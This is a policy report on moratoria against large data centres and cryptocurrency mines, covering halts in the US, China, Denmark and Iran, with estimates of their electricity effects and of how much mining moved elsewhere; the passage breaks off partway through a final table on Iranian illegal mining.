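# Moratoria on Large Computing and Energy Facilities: International Precedents and How They Worked

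## What is a moratorium on large facilities, and how is one imposed?

A moratorium on large facilities is a halt on new approvals, new connections or continued operation for a whole class of sites. The authority imposing it either declares it temporary or promises to lift it once some condition is met. Governments imposed moratoria on nuclear power stations in the 1970s, and public bodies and utilities have since used them against gas connections, shale-gas wells, cryptocurrency mines and data centres. They have recently become common in the United States. By August 2026, local governments there had enacted more than 530 laws banning or restricting data centres, according to a press count in the Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* A tracker that covers only moratoria, cited in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026),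 listed 127 jurisdictions besides New York State.

### The facilities and their appetite for power

A data centre is a building that houses computer servers, storage devices and network equipment. Roughly half of its electricity runs the computers and about 40% runs the cooling. The largest kind, usually owned by one cloud or AI company, is called "hyperscale". *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), a guide for the US Congress, defines a hyperscale data centre as having at least 5,000 servers and 10,000 square feet, though some cover a million square feet. Lawmakers set their own thresholds, which rarely match.

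A cryptocurrency mine is also a building (or a row of shipping containers) full of computers, but the computers do only one job. Bitcoin and several other currencies rely on proof-of-work, which the Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026) explains. Miners take a batch of transactions, add a guessed number, and run both through a fixed formula. They repeat this with new guesses until the result begins with the required number of zeros. The first miner to succeed adds the batch to the shared ledger and receives new coins, while the others earn nothing for the electricity they used on that batch. The hashrate, or number of guesses per second, measures how much mining takes place and where.

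The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) reported in *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) that a typical American cryptocurrency mine has 10,000 to 20,000 machines. The operators of two mines in Rockdale, Texas, estimated that each mine could need up to 500 megawatts, according to the same report. Miners can pack the machines into containers and move them to places with cheaper power. A moratorium in one place is therefore prone to leakage, which means that it loses part of its effect because the activity moves elsewhere.

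The megawatt (MW) measures the rate at which a site draws power, and a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW. Grid companies often quote megavolt-amperes (MVA) instead, which come to roughly the same number. A site drawing 1 MW all year uses 8,760 megawatt-hours. The average American household bought 10.8 megawatt-hours in 2022, by the figures in the EIA's *How much electricity does an American home use?*, so:

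- 1 MW matches about 810 homes.
- 50 MW matches about 41,000 homes, a small city.
- 1 GW matches about 810,000 homes. It is also the output of a typical nuclear reactor, according to Mueller (2021), in *How Much Power Does A Nuclear Reactor Produce?*, and about a seventh of Denmark's peak demand as The Next Web (2026) gives it.

Traditional data centres draw 10 to 25 MW and hyperscale AI centres can exceed 100 MW, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *Artificial intelligence*. Developers in Louisiana are planning a 5 GW data centre.

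The developers of nearly all these sites want a grid connection. The grid consists of power plants, high-voltage transmission lines that carry power over long distances, and low-voltage distribution lines that deliver it to most homes and businesses. A large customer needs a physical link to the network and a connection agreement, the contract that entitles the site to draw a stated amount of power. The grid operator, the company that runs the network, decides whether to offer an agreement, and projects without one wait in the connection queue. The wait can be long because utilities typically take several years longer to build lines and power plants than developers take to build a data centre. In *Large Load Reform*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, put the wait at up to seven years in some US regions.

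### Five instruments

A large facility needs permission from several bodies, and each can halt only the step it controls, so the effect of a moratorium depends heavily on the instrument used to impose it.

Towns, cities and counties impose planning and zoning freezes. Officials stop accepting or deciding applications to build, which halts projects at an early stage. Some freezes also apply to later stages. In 2025, DeKalb County, Georgia, suspended decisions on rezonings and building permits, and also on certificates of occupancy, which a finished building needs before anyone may use it.

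Not all American localities have the power to impose a moratorium, according to Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction*. Statutes in New Hampshire, Oregon and Minnesota grant it expressly. New York's attorney general and courts in Louisiana have found it in the police power, a government's general authority to protect health and welfare, but Pennsylvania's Supreme Court rejected that reasoning in 2001. West Virginia's legislature has forbidden local governments to limit "high impact" data centres in any way. Where the power exists, a council must nearly always set a time limit, define the moratorium's scope without discrimination, state a valid public purpose, and find that it needs the time to study effects or rewrite its rules.

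Grid operators, or the regulators above them, can refuse new connections. A refusal stops a project even if it has planning permission, and it may cover factories and other large users as well as data centres. It does not stop a site that generates its own power. One analysis that Lawson and colleagues cite found that a quarter of planned US data-centre capacity was meant to run that way, although only 2 GW of it was operating by mid-2026. Most developers therefore still need the grid operator's consent.

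An environment agency can withhold a permit, such as one for air emissions, but this stops only projects that need one. Under New York's 2026 order, a data centre that needs only local approvals can go ahead, as the law firm Foley notes in *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026).

An order to cut off power applies to facilities that are already running. A national government usually gives the order, and the grid operator or local utility carries it out. Iran and Kazakhstan restricted cryptocurrency mining in the early 2020s because of worries about reliable supply. Texas has a milder rule under which large customers that connect to the transmission network after 2025 must accept power cuts during grid emergencies, according to the Compute Law Blog. Those cuts are not a moratorium because they end with the emergency, but they give the operator the same physical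 control over the power supply.

Finally, a legislature can write a ban into statute. Such a ban can cover every stage from first application to daily operation and override councils and agencies, but it is hard to get passed and signed. Maine's legislature approved a statewide data-centre moratorium in 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, as reported in NationofChange's *States introduce temporary moratoriums, strict conditional restrictions pausing new construction* (2026). New York's legislature passed a one-year halt that June, which the New York State Senate announced in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026), but the governor issued her own order while the bill was still unsigned. China's central government, which faces no such veto, used official notices in place of a statute in 2021.

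### Four design choices

Halts that use the same instrument can differ greatly in what they stop, and much depends on the size threshold. New York's governor set the threshold at 50 MW, while the legislature's bill set it at 20 MW. Traditional data centres, at 10 to 25 MW, all fall below the governor's threshold, but the bill would cover the larger ones. Groton, Connecticut, used floor area instead and paused anything above 5,000 square feet. Floor area is easy to check on a plan but is a poor guide to electricity use, since the power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

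Moratoria also vary widely in length. Ypsilanti, Michigan, paused permits for 60 days in March 2026, while Harvey County, Kansas, adopted a halt that runs to the end of 2028. State statutes often cap a local moratorium at one year. In *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, recommends at least 180 days so that residents have time to learn about the issue and take part. Shorter halts are legally safer, however, because they weaken a landowner's claim that the government has in effect taken the property and owes compensation.

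Drafters must also decide which projects to exempt because they were approved, contracted or under way before the halt. The exemption usually depends on whether a project had been approved or had a complete application by a set date. According to the City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), developers in the North Carolina city can keep building if they had approval or had submitted a complete application by 8 June 2026, the day of the council's vote, and existing data centres can keep running. New York's governor similarly exempted projects with complete applications, and added exemptions by purpose, including medical care and education. Generous exemptions make a halt easier to defend in court, but they also mean that construction can continue for years after the vote, so the number of new approvals will fall long before the number of new buildings does.

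The last choice is what ends the moratorium. Some moratoria expire on a set date. Others last until an event, such as the completion of a study or the arrival of new grid capacity, so their length depends on whoever controls that event. New York's order has no fixed deadline and runs until a state department finishes an environmental review. However, Axios, in *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026), reported a pause of "up to one year", and the governor has spoken of about a year.

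### One project under different rules

Suppose a company plans a 100 MW data centre. When a halt begins on 1 July, the company holds zoning approval and needs no further permit from the county. It has applied for an air permit, but the state agency has not yet marked the application complete. The company is in the connection queue but has no connection agreement.

- A county planning freeze that exempts approved projects leaves this one alone. Had the council voted before granting the zoning approval, the project would have stopped.
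- A state permit pause at 50 MW that exempts only complete applications stops it. Finishing the paperwork in June would have saved it. So would shrinking the site to 49 MW, at the price of half the computing, unless the state later lowered the threshold to 20 MW.
- A refusal of new large connections stops it whatever permits it holds. The company could build a gas plant on site, but then it would need the air permit more than ever.
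- An order cutting off power to operating data centres has no effect yet, because nothing is operating. It would still frighten the lenders.
- A statute banning every new data centre above 20 MW, with no exemptions, ends the project and may well start a lawsuit.

The effect of a moratorium also depends on how long it lasts. If the grid operator cannot supply 100 MW to a company's facility for another four years, a 150-day pause on permits barely delays the project. If the pause lasts until a new transmission line enters service, the company's financing could expire before it ends.

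### Stated reasons, and when a pause stops being a pause

Authorities usually give some mix of four reasons for a moratorium: a shortage of power, harm to neighbours, emissions, and the need for time to write rules. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* lists electricity rates, water use, air quality, noise and light pollution as local concerns. Officials and grid planners raised similar concerns about cryptocurrency mines a few years earlier. The claim about electricity rates is true only in some places. According to the IEA, new demand can raise prices where supply is tight and lower them where a system has power to spare, because more customers then share the fixed costs.

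The reason for a moratorium suggests when it should end. A council that wants time to write rules can lift its moratorium when the rules are ready, and a grid operator short of capacity can do so when new lines come into service. A moratorium meant to limit emissions has no such natural end unless the authority sets one, for example by allowing sites that supply their own clean power.

A temporary pause ends on a declared date or when a declared condition is met, while a permanent ban stays in force unless a new decision reverses it. A pause can lead to a ban, as in Groton, where the town banned data centres larger than 12,500 square feet after its one-year pause.

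A de facto moratorium, in which rules or refusals stop nearly all new projects, is harder to spot because no authority has declared a halt. The usual example is Ireland's tests for a grid connection offer. According to the legal blog barnoldlaw (2024), the criteria are whether the site is in a constrained part of the grid, whether it can bring generation or storage at least equal to its own demand, and whether it can cut its use on request. A developer can apply at any time but may have no realistic prospect of passing.

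In 2026 Energinet, Denmark's national grid operator, wanted to suspend large grid connections. The Danish Energy Agency (Energistyrelsen) examined whether operators may temporarily do this in the memo *Mulighed for midlertidigt at sætte nettilslutninger i bero* (2026). Danish law entitles anyone to use the network for a fee and has no clause that lets an operator refuse for lack of capacity. EU law permits such refusals, but only case by case, with reasons, and for a shortage that exists now. The agency concluded that a general pause could be lawful if the operators documented the capacity problem and set a clear time limit. Shelving applications without such a limit could count as a de facto refusal.

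The table lists the main halts and the length the authorities initially declared for each, which often differed from the actual length.

| Place | Year | Instrument | Declared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 1976 | Statute against new nuclear plants | Until the US government approves a permanent means of waste disposal |
| Amsterdam and Haarlemmermeer | 2019 | Planning freeze | One year |
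| Singapore | 2019 | Freeze on state land for data centres | None given |
| Westchester County, New York | 2019 | Refusal of new gas connections | None given |
| England | 2019 | Withheld consent for fracking | Until new evidence on safety |
| China | 2021 | National ban on cryptocurrency mining | Permanent |
| Ireland | 2021 | Connection tests (de facto) | None given |
| Kazakhstan | 2022 | Power cut-off for miners | One week |
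| British Columbia | 2022 | Refusal of new mining connections | 18 months |
| New York State | 2022 | Statute withholding air permits from some mines | Two years |
| Denmark | 2026 | Pause on large grid connections | Temporary |
| Charlotte, North Carolina | 2026 | Planning freeze | 150 days |
| New York State | 2026 | Withheld environmental permits | Until a review ends, about one year |

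## What happened when China banned cryptocurrency mining?

In mid-2021 Chinese authorities shut down most of the world's largest cryptocurrency-mining industry within about six weeks.

Cheap power had drawn miners to China, which supplied 75.5% of the world's Bitcoin hashrate in September 2019. About 90% of Chinese mining took place in four provinces: Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia, which rely on coal, and Sichuan and Yunnan, which have abundant hydropower. Many miners moved their machines between provinces with the seasons. In 2020, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9% at the start of the rainy season to 61.1% at its peak, while Xinjiang's fell from 55.1% to 9.6%, according to *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021). Owners used to moving their machines every year could also move them abroad. China's share of world mining had fallen to 46% by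 April 2021, before the national crackdown began.

### From draft rules to power cuts

The central government had restricted cryptocurrency trading since 2017 but had left mining alone. Inner Mongolia acted first, publishing draft guidelines in February 2021 that banned new mines but let existing ones continue (George, Han and Salvo, 2026, *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries*). The province had missed its 2020 target for reducing energy consumption, and in March it announced that it would phase out mining entirely (Dialogue Earth, *‘Great mining migration’*).

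The national decision came on 21 May, at a meeting of the State Council's Financial Stability and Development Committee. The official English account, China’s State Council's *Vice-premier calls on preventing financial risks* (2021), is mostly about monetary policy, lending and the exchange rate. Mining appears in one clause, in a list of financial risks, where officials are to "combat mining and trading of bitcoin". The account gives no deadline, no size threshold and no exemptions. Provincial governments worked out the details over the next four weeks:

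- **25 May:** Inner Mongolia released eight measures to punish mining.
- **9 June:** Officials in Xinjiang ordered mines at industrial plants to shut down.
- **12 June:** The Yunnan Energy Bureau said it would cut off miners' power and close any firm that broke the new rules.
- **18 June:** Two Sichuan agencies ordered local electricity companies to "screen, clean up and terminate" mining projects and to stop supplying them at once. They also barred local authorities from approving new ones.

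The Sichuan notice required power companies to look for mines and disconnect them. A mine can avoid a licensing office, but a mine on the grid cannot easily hide from its power company, because few other customers draw a large load that stays the same day and night. Inner Mongolia's February draft had exempted existing mines, but the June orders did not. Some firms had seven days to close, and one industry expert cited by Dialogue Earth estimated that 90% of China's mining centres had gone offline by the end of June.

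Besides the financial risk, officials had concluded that cryptocurrency mining was raising demand for coal, some of it from illegal and dangerous pits, according to a Bloomberg report in Fortune's *What helped spur China's crypto crackdown?* (2021). Where the miners went after the ban matters a great deal if the aim was to cut emissions, but not if it was to get them out of the Chinese financial system.

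### What the electricity records show

Miners have reason to hide their location after a ban, so George and colleagues looked for the effect in electricity records. They collected monthly consumption and generation data for 31 Chinese provinces from January 2018 to July 2023 and used a difference-in-differences design. If, hypothetically, electricity use grew by 2% in the four mining provinces after the ban and by 7% in the others, the method would estimate the ban's effect at minus 5 percentage points. The real calculation also adjusts for the weather, each province's usual seasonal pattern and growth trend, and shocks that hit the whole country in the same month, such as a change in the Bitcoin price. The method assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the ban, as they did in the year before it.

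Monthly electricity use in each of the four mining provinces fell by 1,170 gigawatt-hours (GWh), or about 5%, relative to other provinces. The total drop of 4,679 GWh a month was 0.59% of China's consumption and about as much as Portugal uses. It is equivalent to a constant 6.4 GW, the output of six typical nuclear reactors.

The Cambridge estimate of the whole Bitcoin network's electricity use, about 120,000 GWh a year in 2021, provides a rough check. China's 46% share of that would be 55,000 GWh, nearly the same as twelve months of the measured fall (56,000 GWh).

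The match is this close partly by luck, because the estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 2,500 GWh per province to a small rise, and the result is statistically significant only at the 10% level. A variant that weights the comparison provinces to resemble the mining provinces more closely gives a fall of 1,039 GWh, significant at the 5% level.

George and colleagues tested two other possible explanations for the fall. The first was that the mining provinces had stricter Covid-19 lockdowns, but an index of restrictions and satellite measurements of night-time light showed no such difference. The second was China's system of energy targets. In June 2021 the national planning agency gave nine provinces, including Yunnan and Xinjiang, its most serious warning for missing their targets, and officials there might have restricted every heavy user of power.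 When the researchers controlled for lockdowns, night-time light and the warnings together, the fall was 1,190 GWh, almost unchanged.

Those controls probably miss other causes of the drop in electricity use in Inner Mongolia. Use there fell by 2,867 GWh a month, about 60% of the total drop for the four provinces. Yet according to the seasonal figures that Rauchs reported, all the provinces outside Xinjiang and Sichuan together had only about 30% of Chinese Bitcoin mining. The control for warnings does not cover Inner Mongolia, which was not among the nine provinces that received one. But it had missed its own energy target the year before, and if its officials also curbed other heavy industry in 2021, the estimated effect of the mining ban would include those cuts. The national total is therefore more believable than the breakdown by province.

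Electricity use fell by 1,738 GWh in Yunnan and 444 GWh in Xinjiang. In Sichuan it rose by an estimated 354 GWh, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. George and colleagues suggest that mining there went underground, since Sichuan has many small dams that can supply a mine without going through the grid, and that the provincial government was lenient at first. The government took four weeks to issue strict orders. The small dams can explain only part of this result, because miners who left the grid in June would have lowered recorded consumption unless the official figures also count power from such dams. Seasonal migration may also have hidden some of the ban's effect. Few machines were in Sichuan in the dry months anyway, so a year-round average understates any effect in the wet months.

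After the ban, fossil-fuel generation fell by 953 GWh a month, or 5.5%, in each mining province, and national carbon emissions fell by about 0.35%. Wind and solar output did not change. Even in Yunnan, where more than 80% of electricity is renewable, the fall was in fossil generation. Dams probably kept running and sold their power to other buyers, while coal plants, which operators can turn down, produced less. Two very large dams opened in the region in June 2021, which makes the ban's effect harder to isolate, but fossil generation also fell in Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia, where hydropower capacity hardly changed.

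### Following the machines to America

China makes most of the world's mining machines, so its customs records indicate where mining went after the ban. George and colleagues compared exports of mining equipment with exports of similar goods, such as scanners and keyboards, both to countries that already had large mines and to countries that did not. After the ban, exports of mining equipment to the countries with large mines rose by 30% relative to the similar goods. Most of the increase, about $34 million a month, went to the United States. American customs records, which use different product codes, give a similar figure of $39 million.

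American imports of mining machines from all countries also rose, by 58% relative to similar products, and the increase peaked several months after the ban. American companies were evidently buying new machines to fill the gap left by Chinese miners, as well as second-hand equipment from closed Chinese mines.

Bitcoin pays out new coins at a roughly constant rate however many machines compete for them, so when the Chinese machines shut down, every remaining miner earned more for the same electricity. This gave miners a strong incentive to run more machines elsewhere. The world's total hashrate, the number of guesses all machines make per second, fell to 57 exahashes per second (EH/s, or billions of billions of guesses per second) on 27 June 2021. By 21 December it was back at 194 EH/s, close to its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it reached a record of 248 EH/s, according to the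 Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022).

Electricity use rose in Texas, Georgia, New York, Kentucky and California, the American states that already had large mines. Compared with other states, each used an extra 416 GWh a month, or 2.4%. The increase was in commercial and industrial use, and households used no more than before. That pattern is consistent with mining, but also with other kinds of business growth.

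Fossil-fuel plants supplied most of the extra power. George and colleagues examined the output of 1,250 such plants and found the clearest change at old coal plants, which produced about 42 GWh a month (about 10%) more in the mining states than elsewhere. Gas plants and newer coal plants did not produce more. Output from old coal plants in the other states was falling over the same period, so much of the difference is a decline that the mining states avoided. The mining that left China in effect kept some American coal plants near the end of their lives running for a few more years.

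### How much of the saving leaked away?

Leakage is the rise abroad divided by the fall at home. The published estimate is 31 to 37%, but these two numbers are not the ends of a margin of error. The lower one is for electricity use and the higher one for fossil-fuel generation. Both come from a single calculation in which George and colleagues pooled the Chinese provinces with 48 American states. For electricity use, it goes as follows:

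- Fall in China: 4 provinces × 1,692 GWh = 6,768 GWh a month.
- Rise in the United States: 5 states × 419 GWh = 2,095 GWh a month.
- Leakage: 2,095 ÷ 6,768 = 31%.

For fossil generation, the fall is 4 × 1,421 GWh and the rise is 5 × 426 GWh, which gives 37%.

The fall of 1,692 GWh per province is much larger than the 1,170 GWh from the comparison within China, apparently because the results were misread. The pooled equation has one term for the change in mining areas of either country and another for the *extra* change in Chinese ones. The −1,692 figure is only the extra change. The full change in a Chinese mining province is the sum of both terms, 419 − 1,692 = −1,273 GWh, which is close to the 1,170 GWh estimate. The published calculation therefore overstates the Chinese fall and understates the leakage. The table gives the results using the sum, along with those from separate estimates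 for each country.

| Measure | Method | Fall in China (GWh a month) | Rise in the US (GWh a month) | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | As published | 6,768 | 2,095 | 31% |
| Electricity use | Pooled, corrected | 5,094 | 2,095 | 41% |
| Electricity use | Separate estimates | 4,679 | 2,078 | 44% |
| Fossil generation | As published | 5,684 | 2,130 | 37% |
| Fossil generation | Pooled, corrected | 3,980 | 2,130 | 54% |
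| Fossil generation | Separate estimates | 3,812 | 2,056 | 54% |

The estimate for the United States is also shaky. Georgia had 31% of the country's hashrate at the end of 2021, Texas 11% and California 8%, but the estimated rise in electricity use is 172 GWh in Georgia, 795 GWh in Texas and 759 GWh in California. About three-quarters of the estimated national increase comes from two states with about a fifth of the mining, and George and colleagues found no press reports of large mines in California. Without California, the rise falls to 313 GWh in each of four states, and leakage in electricity use, by the separate estimates, falls from 44% to 27%.

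However, the calculation includes only one destination, the United States. George and colleagues had no monthly figures for electricity consumption in Kazakhstan, Russia or Iran. Kazakhstan's share of world hashrate more than doubled between April and August 2021, before power shortages led the government to cut miners off. In July 2021 Bitmain, a Beijing company and the largest maker of mining machines, agreed to send a batch of them to a 180 MW coal-powered site in Kazakhstan.

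Mining that shifted to the United States probably offset between a quarter and a half of China's electricity saving within two years, and mining that shifted elsewhere offset an unknown further amount. The ban still reduced the combined electricity use of China and the United States by about 3,000 GWh a month, based on the corrected figures.

### Did Chinese mining really fall to zero?

Estimates of each country's share of mining usually come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. Its researchers work with mining pools, groups of miners who combine their computing power (hashrate) and split the rewards. A pool can see the internet address each member connects from, and the researchers use these addresses to add up the hashrate by country. The table combines figures from Rauchs's account of the exodus, from Rauchs (2021), from *Geographic shift*, and from the Centre's later update.

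| Country | September 2019 | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 75.5% | 46% | 0% | 21.1% |
| United States | 4.1% | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 1.4% | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Russia | – | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% |

The method has two weaknesses. First, the data came from only four pools, which together had about 37% of the network's computing power and whose members may not be typical. Second, miners can connect through a different country by using a virtual private network (VPN) or another proxy service. Fortune (2021) warned of this when the figure of zero first came out. Proxy use may explain why Ireland and Germany together appeared to have 9% of world mining in August 2021, although neither has a known mining industry of that size.

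Few miners would normally use a distant proxy, because it delays their messages to the network, and a miner who reports a correct guess late may lose the reward to somebody else. Under a ban, though, losing a little income is better than being found by the power company.

Anyone can estimate the hashrate of the whole network from how quickly miners find correct guesses, without knowing where the miners are. That hashrate dropped by 38% in June 2021, so the shutdown was real and very large. But China's share had been 46% in April, and if mining in other countries held steady, that drop would mean about a sixth of the Chinese machines never stopped.

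Then in September 2021 China's recorded hashrate jumped from zero to 30 EH/s, or 22% of the world total. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance considers it unlikely that miners could have found or built that many hidden sites in a month. It thinks it more likely that many miners had kept mining all summer behind foreign proxies, then became confident enough to switch to Chinese ones. The hashrate recorded in Ireland and Germany in August, about 11 EH/s, could account for roughly a third of what reappeared. Miners either routed the rest through addresses in countries with real mining industries, where nobody would notice it, or restarted it in September.

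The recorded zero was therefore almost certainly wrong, although most Chinese mining did stop for a time. The error has little effect on the electricity estimates, because George and colleagues used the Cambridge data only to decide which provinces and states counted as mining areas.

### The return of covert mining

Mining in China has continued since then. The Cambridge series in the table ends in January 2022, and the more recent estimates come from Hashrate Index, a data service owned by Luxor, which sells equipment and software to miners. According to Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026), its analysts combine data from mining pools with records of machine sales and of the software that machines run. Their percentages are therefore not strictly comparable with Cambridge's.

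Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) put China at 14.1% of world hashrate in late 2025, or about 145 EH/s. That December, officials shut down mines in Xinjiang and about 400,000 machines went offline, and the estimate for early 2026 fell to 125 EH/s (Philpot, 2026, *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*). Philpot's latest update, for the third quarter of 2026, puts China at 115 EH/s, or 12.2% of the world total, behind only the United States and Russia. Philpot attributes the recent decline to enforcement in Xinjiang, but a low Bitcoin price was also pushing miners out of business nearly everywhere, and China's share of world hashrate has risen slightly since the start of the year.

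In absolute terms, 115 EH/s is more than China had before the ban, when its 46% share of a nearly 200 EH/s network was about 90 EH/s. Power consumption may not have recovered, though, because newer machines make far more guesses with the same electricity.

Sales figures support the idea that mining in China has revived. Canaan, a large manufacturer of mining machines, earned 2.8% of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3% in 2024, according to Coinspeaker's *China’s Underground Bitcoin Mining Rebounds to 14% of Global Hashrate Despite Ban*. People in the supply chain told TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) that batches of machines were going to Xinjiang, although the magazine could not verify where they ended up. A miner in Xinjiang said in a report carried by LexisNexis that much of the energy there cannot be sent elsewhere, so people use it locally. The 2021 ban relied on power companies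 to find illegal miners, but a company with electricity it cannot otherwise sell has little reason to look hard for them.

### Ethereum's switch away from mining

The owners of mining machines can also avoid a restriction without moving them. Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, ended mining all at once on 15 September 2022, though no government had ordered it to. Its developers replaced proof-of-work with proof-of-stake, in which the network randomly picks the people who confirm transactions, with odds proportional to the coins they have pledged as a deposit. The new system uses an estimated 99.95% less energy.

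Bitcoin miners use chips that can do nothing else, but Ethereum miners mostly used graphics processors, which also run games and AI models, so their machines still had value after the switch. George and colleagues found that just after the switch, the hashrates of Ethereum Classic, Ravencoin and Ergo, which suit the same chips, had some of their largest daily gains ever, while Bitcoin's did not change. Across five currencies, the gain was 245 terahashes per second (TH/s, or trillions of guesses per second), compared with the roughly 830 TH/s that Ethereum had just lost. They conclude that owners who moved their machines to other currencies offset about 30% of the saving almost at once.

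That percentage is rough. George and colleagues acknowledge that a guess in one currency can take more work than a guess in another, so adding them up is not strictly valid. Their total also includes 60 TH/s from Litecoin and Dogecoin, which miners produce mostly with a different kind of specialised chip. Without those two, the figure is 22%. Counting only the gain in Ethereum Classic, whose formula is nearly the same as Ethereum's old one, gives 17%. However, the estimate may be too low, because it covers only the first days and misses chips that their owners later sold for other uses.

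The estimate of the electricity saved is harder to believe. Comparing the 30 days before and after the switch gives a fall of 16.6 GWh in hourly US electricity use, while comparing the full year before and after gives 6.8 GWh. A drop of 16.6 GWh every hour is 16.6 GW, more than two and a half times the estimated effect of China's ban. Yet according to George and colleagues, Ethereum mining worldwide had used only about as much energy as Paraguay or Ghana. The switch came in mid-September, when Americans turn off their air conditioning, and the adjustment for weather probably did not remove all of the seasonal drop.

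## Can a mining ban be enforced where electricity is cheap and the state is weak?

China's power companies could find large mines and disconnect them. Enforcement is harder in Iran, where most miners run a few machines each, on subsidised or stolen power, in buildings that already have a connection. Most Iranian mining has stayed outside the law under every rule the government has tried. Kazakhstan and Russia have also restricted mining to protect their grids, but their mines are larger, and Russia's restrictions cover only some regions.

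### What one machine earns

The Bitcoin network pays out about 450 new coins a day, and a miner can expect a share equal to its share of the world's hashrate. Hashrate Index's figures for the third quarter of 2026 imply a world total of about 943 EH/s. A machine that makes 100 TH/s would earn about 0.000048 bitcoin a day, or $3.34 if a bitcoin sells for $70,000.

Whether that covers the power bill depends on what type of customer the owner poses as. Iranian farms pay less than 0.2 US cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh), while licensed miners pay about 10 cents, the same price at which power is exported. These prices come from Mohammad Allahdad, head of the state electricity company Tavanir, as reported by عسگری (2026) in *استخراج غیرمجاز رمزارز سالانه 2.5میلیارد دلار به کشور خسارت می‌زند*. The table applies them to a fairly modern machine and to an older one. The older one matches what the Iranian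 parliament's research centre assumes is typical in Iran, according to عسگری (2026) in *۱۴ درصد ناترازی تابستان زیر سر ماینرها بود*.

| Per day | Newer machine (100 TH/s, 3 kW) | Older machine (14 TH/s, 1.4 kW) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.34 | $0.47 |
| Electricity used | 72 kWh | 33.6 kWh |
| Result at 0.2 cents per kWh | $3.20 profit | $0.40 profit |
| Result at 10 cents per kWh | $3.86 loss | $2.89 loss |
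| Break-even electricity price | 4.6 cents | 1.4 cents |

These calculations leave out cooling, fees and the price of the machine. At the farm tariff, the newer machine makes money if a bitcoin sells for more than about $3,000. At the export price, the threshold is about $151,000. Someone who bypasses the meter pays nothing for electricity, but the farm tariff is so low that theft adds only 14 cents a day to the profit.

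Cheap power also keeps old machines in use. The older model uses more than three times as much electricity per guess as the newer one and loses money wherever power costs more than 1.4 cents. A country with very cheap electricity therefore tends to attract machines that are unprofitable elsewhere, and it burns more fuel for each coin mined.

### Licences, seasonal bans and raids in Iran

Iran legalised mining in 2019, according to Particle.news' *Iran Escalates Raids and Bounties on Illegal Bitcoin Mines as Grid Strains*. In May 2021, during a power shortage, the government banned it until 22 September. The country then had 50 licensed mining centres, which used a total of 209 MW, and about 85% of mining was unlicensed, Fortune (2021) reported. Those figures imply that all mining used about 1,400 MW. Officials knew where the licensed centres were, but they had to enlist spies to find the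 unlicensed machines, which people were hiding everywhere from homes to mosques.

The ban seems to have had little effect on hidden mining. Iran still had 3.1% of world hashrate in August 2021, well into the ban, according to Rauchs, compared with 3.4% in early 2020. These shares are only a rough guide, because China's shutdown had changed the world total and Iranian miners had good reason to use foreign proxies.

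Licensed miners paid at least 50 times the farm tariff and were the easiest to switch off in a shortage, so miners had little reason to get a licence. By October 2026, Allahdad estimated that more than 95% of machines were running on unauthorised power.

Raids have not stopped illegal mining. Tavanir said in March 2025 that officials had seized 240,000 machines in three years and that about 700,000 illegal ones were still running, according to Iran International's *Iran says 240,000 cryptocurrency mining rigs seized in crackdown*. At 80,000 seizures a year, an owner had roughly an 11% chance of losing a machine each year. The law allowed confiscation and a fine of up to three times the machine's value. If a newer machine were worth $500, the expected penalty with the maximum fine would be about $230 a year, compared with a profit of nearly $1,170 at the farm tariff.

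The real penalty is probably lower. Allahdad complained that the owners of illegal farms often pay only limited damages. Alireza Salimi, a member of parliament's presiding board, said that gaps in the law prevented effective action and that some miners had clashed with officers.

Raids are expensive because the sites are small. Between 2020 and October 2026, Iranian officials found more than 300,000 machines at 17,000 sites, or about 18 per site. At that rate, Iran would need more than 500 raids to close the equivalent of one typical American mine. Malaysian police face much the same problem. They seized 75,578 machines in 3,049 raids between 2022 and May 2026, about 25 per raid, and made 629 arrests, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026).

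On 2 December 2026 Iran's parliament approved the first article of a bill with harsher penalties, as reported in ПРАЙМ's *В Иране признали незаконным майнинг криптовалюты без разрешения властей* (2026). Unauthorised miners would pay two to four times the cost of the power they had used and lose their equipment, and repeat offenders could go to prison. The size of the fine depends heavily on the price that courts use to value the power. A newer machine uses about 26,000 kWh a year, so the maximum fine for a year's use would be about $10,500 at the export price but only about $210 at the farm tariff. A miner would earn back the $210 in ten weeks.

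The Iranian state may also have mixed motives. The National's *Illegal crypto mining burdening electricity grid, Iranian authorities warn* (2026) notes that the country's rulers have a reputation for using cryptocurrency to get around sanctions. In mid-2026 the US government imposed sanctions on Iran's largest cryptocurrency exchange, which it accused of processing hundreds of millions of dollars for Iran's central bank.

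### How much illegal mining is there?

Nobody measures illegal mining directly, and the Iranian estimates differ by a factor of more than two. The last column of the table shows the power divided by the number of machines. For the research centre, the number of machines is its estimate of Iran's hashrate (10 EH/s at the end of 2025) divided by the 13 to 15 TH/s it assumes for each machine.

| Estimate | Machines | Power (MW) | Power per machine (kW) |
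|---|---|---|---|
| Tavanir, seized by March 2025 | 240,000 | 800 | 3.3 |
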